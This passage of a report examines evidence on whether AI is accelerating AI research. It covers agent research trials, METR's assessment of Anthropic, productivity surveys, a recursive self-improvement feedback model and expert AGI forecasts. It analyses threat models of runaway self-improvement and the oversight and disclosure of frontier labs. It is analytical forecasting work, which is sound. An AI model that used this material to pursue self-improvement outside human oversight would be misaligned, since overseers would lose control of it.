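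That last detail exposes a weakness in tests of this sort. Later models learn about an invention once it is published, so it can no longer be used to test whether they would have found it themselves. Testers need an unpublished invention for each generation of models, so they can't plot a long trend from a single problem. A poor score on one problem also doesn't show how often an agent would succeed on others.

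### Two research questions, two rejections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided leaked answers by using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables, such as spreadsheets, has shifted from the data it was built on. Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's main research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The human authors then graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

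The AI's papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for such things as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had predicted worse, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The group's median forecast was a 30% chance that the papers would get at least a weak acceptance.

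The agents' research judgment was much worse. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the human authors started with, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial data. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It used the roughly 110 hours left before the original deadline to argue that no good detector could exist. One of the human authors called that "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

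They also made poor use of criticism. Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. To check that this wasn't the fault of one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and also failed to make an original contribution.

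Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and after spending months on the same question, they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely. This bias probably didn't decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, but it could have affected which questions the team chose and how they interpreted the failures.

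### What the failures support, and for how long

These trials are fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not take over AI research from people. If a company had replaced its researchers with copies of Claude Opus 4.8, the copies would have kept engineering without tiring but abandoned their best ideas on the first day. The trials are much weaker evidence about AI working alongside people. Agents that run hundreds of experiments can help human researchers test more combinations of methods, even if they choose badly when left alone.

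It is also uncertain how much open-ended research a leap would require. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, argues that progress on tasks with a clear score won't by itself lead to explosive progress. It appeals to Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes half of the research work a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, research overall becomes only about twice as fast.

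The same law, however, implies that most of the acceleration comes when the last slow parts of the work speed up. If AI speeds up 90% of the work a hundredfold, the whole goes about nine times faster, and at 99% it goes about fifty times faster. Poor research judgment may therefore hold AI back a great deal now, and the work may speed up a great deal once developers fix it. Chips and slow experiments could still limit the pace after that.

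Developers may already have the methods to fix this. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, reinforcement learning could train agents to satisfy them. That would combine known methods, much as reasoning models did. But the reviewers in this trial saw only bad papers from the agents, so they may reject almost everything. An easy first check would be to give them the human-written papers too, without identifying which were which.

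AI agents soon got past the engineering failures of the previous winter. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) described four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with AI agents, three of which broke down while the agents were implementing or evaluating their ideas. By summer, the agents in the Kirgis trial got through those stages with little trouble, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and software were different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

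Judgment may improve more slowly than engineering because it is harder to score. But the models that failed these trials are no longer the best available, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have not yet been tested on the same two research questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their trials regularly with new models and more papers. Until someone does, the summer's rejections are a reason to doubt that fully automated research had begun by then, but they are weak evidence that the result will be the same in 2027.

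## What is observed inside AI companies

AI companies mostly use agents to help human researchers rather than replace them. If this help speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and may speed it up again. Outsiders learn about this late because companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed some internal evidence, which is mixed.

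### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, surveys, and documents about research that agents had done on their own. They also interviewed about fifteen key staff on a wide range of subjects, but not the most sensitive ones. thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, notes that Anthropic also withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

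METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

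METR was confident that bigger training runs, the usual explanation for better models, didn't explain this acceleration, because Anthropic's training computing had kept growing but its growth had not sped up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would now be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR considered the 80% very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assisted them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

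METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments that would stop further progress within twelve months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Eleven weeks is also a short time to find every obstacle to something nobody has done before.

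METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers can be checked and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and the index had sometimes lagged behind real-world effects.

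Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster.

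McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but one of the two main numbers is much better supported than the other. The 1.9 compares two rates of growth and has a published interval. The 80% is a guess, and outsiders can't see most of what supports it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast.

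The estimates rose quickly over the autumn. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less confident in that judgment because its models scored too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further gains. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express'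 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company.

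The two figures are compatible under Amdahl's law if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. For every 100 hours of work, the 55 hours done by AI fall to 4.6 and the other 45 remain. The total is just under 50 hours, so the company moves about twice as fast. If AI did its share only six times faster, the total would be about 54 hours. The doubling that staff reported would therefore have raised the company's overall speed by only 9%.

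Nobody has measured the 55%; it is the share that makes the two figures fit. The staff may also be wrong, as developers were in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the main results. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the developers estimated how long each task would take before they knew whether they could use AI, which allowed a fair comparison. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

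These developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 12 by 1.5 gives 8, so an error of that size can't explain most of the gap between 12 and 2. The trial was also small, used much weaker AI, and took place on code the developers knew very well. It shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, but it doesn't show how wrong Anthropic's staff are now.

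METR's follow-up with newer tools suggested a speedup, but the effect was hard to measure because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Speed usually overstates value, because people use a fast tool for tasks that were barely worth doing before. Participants also estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. METR doubted the size of the reported gains, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates than other participants.

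The amount of code produced is less subjective, but it is not a good measure of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that eight times the code still implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Improvement on a single task can also be much larger than improvement in the whole job. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times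 as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast eleven months later. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's research as a whole improved nearly as much.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stricter definition of uplift. Under his definition, AI gives a company a fourfold uplift if the company would be just as happy without AI but with technical staff who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this point with Mythos Preview.

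OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. They would typically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. Giving up four colleagues out of ten implies that six people with agents are worth ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7 times. These answers are also only opinions, but the researchers had to weigh AI against something they value, and the resulting estimate is much closer to METR's 2 than to the Slack polls' 12.

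### Long tasks and reliable ones

OpenAI and Google have also published how often agents finish real tasks inside their companies. Ramez Naam considers this the best evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends suggested that agents could handle tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

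The choice of 80% matters a great deal. OpenAI reports success rates for tasks estimated at two to four hours and at four to eight hours. Fitting the usual S-shaped curve through the middle of each range gives a rough idea of both time horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
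| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Two success rates are very little evidence, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the measured range. But the pattern is plausible. Agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones, perhaps because they lack information that a colleague would have.

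Unreliable agents can still save a lot of time if checking their work is quick. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent gets it right 46% of the time. If checking the result takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends those 20 minutes on every task and redoes the whole task 54% of the time. The average is then 117 minutes instead of 180, which makes the researcher about 1.5 times as fast. If checking takes an hour, the researcher is only 1.15 times as fast, and if it takes 90 minutes, the agent slows the work down, much as AI did for the developers of 2025. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is therefore strong evidence that people can't leave these agents to do research unsupervised, but weak evidence against a doubled pace.

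OpenAI's agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The company warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Such changes could hide progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, or exaggerate it if researchers learn what agents are good at and choose tasks that suit them.

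People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, they said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that a human idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These anecdotes from one team are too few to establish a trend, but they concern the same ability that agents working alone lacked in the summer. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as admitting that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce good research judgment.

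### More computing, or catching up

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing that Anthropic uses to train its models, but research also uses computing to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind explains a large share of the speedup. The argument uses a model of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing<sup>0.45</sup>

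If research computing is fixed, AI has to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress, because 3.5<sup>0.55</sup> is roughly 2. But researchers who produce twice as many ideas need twice as many experiments, so a sensible company would increase computing along with productivity, and doubling both is enough to double progress. Based on the exponents, AI then accounts for 55% of the gain and computing for 45%. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, AI directly caused less than half of the acceleration on these assumptions.

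Tadepalli inferred the increase in research computing from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic certainly bought much more computing overall. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But if spending had been growing about fourfold a year all along, that growth alone can't explain why progress sped up in late 2025. Research computing could explain the speedup only if it grew faster than before, either because total spending accelerated or because Anthropic gave research a larger share.

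The division of credit also depends on the purpose. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then METR's larger share fairly describes what AI caused, since without AI Anthropic would have had no reason to buy it. But a government that wanted to slow the process would care more about Tadepalli's calculation, because limiting research computing would remove much of the gain.

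The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a similar conclusion without using this model. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This seriously challenges the 80% figure but not the 1.9 figure, because they are explaining the same acceleration.

Naam's other explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up. Copying what rivals have already shown to be possible is easier than going first, so a company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while. OpenAI's record gives this some support. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI, only 17% faster than Epoch's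 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. Meanwhile, agent working time per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. If heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace of improvement, OpenAI's models should have improved faster than they did, unless the effect takes time to appear in finished models. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because they use different versions of the index and different starting dates.

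In the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that an unusually large training run could explain the jump in Anthropic's scores with Mythos Preview. If so, progress would slow again once training compute returned to its trend. METR's finding about training compute makes that less likely.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the field's pace also rose by 90% around the arrival of reasoning models. AI contributed little to that near-doubling, so a single doubling at one company can't show whether a new method has raised the pace once or AI is improving AI research and could keep raising it.

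### The feedback loop

Economists describe this kind of feedback with a simple equation. Let R be the stock of research results that AI companies have accumulated, measured by how much they contribute to building better AI. Suppose that

growth of R per year = k × R<sup>r</sup>

where k is a constant. The exponent r combines two opposing effects. Better AI helps researchers find new results, which raises r, but the easiest results go first, which lowers it. Each doubling of R takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. The table supposes that the first doubling takes a year.

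| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% as long as the last | 75 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 71% as long | 3.3 years |

At r = 1, growth is exponential, like money at a fixed rate of interest. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives an infinite amount of research on a definite date. At r = 1.5, that date is about three years and five months after the start. A shortage of chips, electricity or further ideas would intervene first, but a great deal could happen before then. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If r is below 1, R keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last, so AI can help to build AI without causing an explosion.

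Nobody has measured r well for frontier AI. Researchers' estimates for older kinds of software, such as chess programs, fall on both sides of 1 and have wide margins of error. In Greenblatt's model, whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether research computing grows. Suppose AI does all the research, its effective labour rises in proportion to R, and research computing stays fixed. If progress is measured in doublings of R per year, doubling R makes the next doubling 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.46, times as fast, as long as ideas get no harder to find. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling makes the next less than 46% harder. If companies also increase research computing in proportion to R, progress accelerates as long as each doubling makes the next less than twice as hard.

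METR did not find strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, which suggests that ideas are not getting harder to find very quickly. This is the most relevant evidence about r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR was unsure of it. But OpenAI said in September that computing could become a more important constraint as other obstacles disappeared, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

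Anthropic's acceleration isn't yet enough to determine r either. In this model, the growth rate doubles each time R quadruples if r is 1.5, but only after R has grown about a thousandfold if r is 1.1. Nobody knows how much R grew over the past year, and outside inputs also grew. If the pace doubled again by late 2027 without a similar increase in computing or staff, that would be much stronger evidence that r is above 1. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old rate, the acceleration would look more like the one-time gain from reasoning models.

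### Acceleration as a warning

Christiano expected an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is excellent at it, and that has happened. Anthropic's models could not yet make the most important research contributions on their own, but METR thinks they were already responsible for most of a doubling in the company's pace. This counts against the most abrupt version of Yudkowsky's view, in which AI is of little use to AI research until it can suddenly do everything.

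It doesn't rule out a threshold, however. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor helps explain why. A pile of uranium that can't sustain a chain reaction still multiplies neutrons from an outside source. If each neutron produces on average half a neutron in the next generation, the pile doubles the source's output, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2. At 0.9 it multiplies the output tenfold, and at 0.99 a hundredfold. Above 1 it no longer needs the source. Human researchers may be like the source, in which case we would expect a doubled pace well before AI research could sustain itself. Fermi's team used this multiplication to predict when the first reactor would start, because they could take new readings as they added layers and knew how to interpret them. AI researchers have no theory nearly as good, and they don't know how much further AI has to go.

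The warning also came slowly. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in October 2025. In spring 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd still thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress had accelerated (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR did not report a doubling until November, more than a year after the change began. Even specialists had expected less. According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If AI research accelerates further, more progress will happen during a year's delay.

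People inside the companies saw signs earlier, and some acted on them. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. Yudkowsky had predicted that evidence of approaching AGI would remain open to dispute, and this evidence is still open to dispute.

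Better disclosure could shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings and may require only narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. These terms are considerably better than those of the November assessment, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. For now, weaker systems have arrived first, as gradualists expected,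 and outsiders learn how these systems affect research mainly when the companies allow it.

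## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how they did

People outside AI companies often rely on what experts expect. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached. Each person saw only some of the questions, and about 300 people answered each of three questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI.

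| Question | Responses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| If AI does nearly all research and development, could the feedback make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years? | 299 | 29% thought this argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely |
| Once machines can do every task better than people, how likely is a dramatic speedup in technological progress, such as tenfold? | 298 | Median of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty |
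| From the same point, how likely are machines vastly better than people at all professions? | 282 | Median of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty |

The typical researcher thought a quick explosion unlikely but far from impossible. But in the last two questions, the two years begin only when AI reaches what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much higher standard than AGI, so a leap from today's systems to AGI could be over before the two years began. We can therefore learn little from these answers about how likely such a leap is.

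AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from changed expectations.

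The wording of AI Impacts' survey questions changed the forecasts more than eight years of progress did. Respondents to the 2024 survey expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2098. Machines that can do every task better can presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. People who cite such surveys as reassurance can therefore choose between a wait of 18 years and one of 74. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* called progress slow and incremental, and added that most experts and superforecasters put AGI closer to 50 or 100 years away.

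It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and people at the leading companies, who know the most about the newest systems, were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

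### Whether current methods are enough

Sceptics also often cite a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence about whether larger versions of existing systems would be enough, but the question didn't cover how soon somebody would find whatever else is necessary.

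A more recent poll suggests that many researchers expect to find the breakthrough needed for AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the answers that a small sample of 103 researchers gave the news site Cybernews in early October. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 52% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. But 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. The two groups add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have believed both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is at most five years away. The two views are compatible. In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, the investor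 Paul Graham says that AI insiders seem to believe they need several new discoveries and expect to make them, given the past rate of discovery.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry or at policy think tanks. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

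The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported the panel's best-known result, a figure of 23% for the fastest of its scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Readers objected that this was not a probability. The question had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest to what had happened. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose the fastest scenario. The institute then revised its report. The figure still shows that panelists expected a sizable minority to see progress as rapid by 2030, but it doesn't give the odds of a leap.

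Portfolio adds that the median LEAP expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, and that the public expected less than the experts in 71% of forecasts. It isn't obvious whom to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 short-term questions from an earlier tournament about AI, nuclear war and other risks, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

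### Greenblatt's missing jumps

Forecasters who publish and revise their reasoning show more clearly than surveys how people draw conclusions from the state of AI. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments that progress might become very fast that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought an AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than in the past but had not involved any very large jumps.

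He lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but for 2033 only from 50% to 45%. He expected time horizons to keep doubling about every 170 days. Going from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to one month of work takes between eight and nine doublings, or four years at that rate. He thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research between three months and a year and a half after that. Most ways of automating all AI research before 2028 therefore seemed to need a large advance that would break the trend.

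This is a careful version of the reassuring argument, because Greenblatt treated the missing jumps as real but weak evidence. Lowering the probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15% follows from Bayes' rule if a year without jumps is about half as likely when full automation is coming by then as when it isn't. One reader suspected that even this was too much to conclude from GPT-5, because OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors rather than the strongest one it could build.

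Progress then outpaced the forecast. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about three hours, and doubling every 170 days would have brought it to about eight hours by April 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that month was sixteen hours. The forecast was off by only one doubling in eight months, but that error removed much of the reason for expecting a longer wait.

### AI 2027 moves back and forth

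*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. The project's *AI Futures Model*, from December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

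Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, and the scenario had predicted 85%. The 65% came from averaging the results by category. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually would have given 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

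At 65% of the depicted speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so it moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, then expected full automation of coding in 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too generous, because it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The project itself estimated that the speedup AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The objection was strong at the time, because the whole scenario depends on that speedup. The same measure later led to the sharpest revision in the other direction.

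In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. It also introduced a simple method for predicting when AI will take over coding. The method takes how many times as fast AI makes programmers today, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and assumes the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently doubled programmers' speed, that the gain would double every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when AI made programmers about 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. The other rows of the table replace his guesses with other values the update discusses.

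| Speed with AI in August 2026 | Gain doubles every | Coding fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 times (Kokotajlo's rough lower limit) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The dates in the first and last rows are three years apart, almost entirely because of uncertainty about how useful AI is to programmers now. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. But he had supplied the guesses for all three methods, and the update acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

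### The November revision

The estimates changed abruptly after METR's report on Anthropic. A doubled pace, with AI causing about 80% of the increase, means that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

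All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They used several methods:

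| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each extra point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
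| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | During 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but the methods are less independent than they look, because most rely on METR's report, Anthropic's data or what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. If something made Anthropic's year unusual, most of the dates would be wrong in the same direction. The earliest date is the least trustworthy because it comes from the few runs of the August model in which AI had already sped up progress by 1.7 times, and those conditions were very unlikely according to the model itself. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

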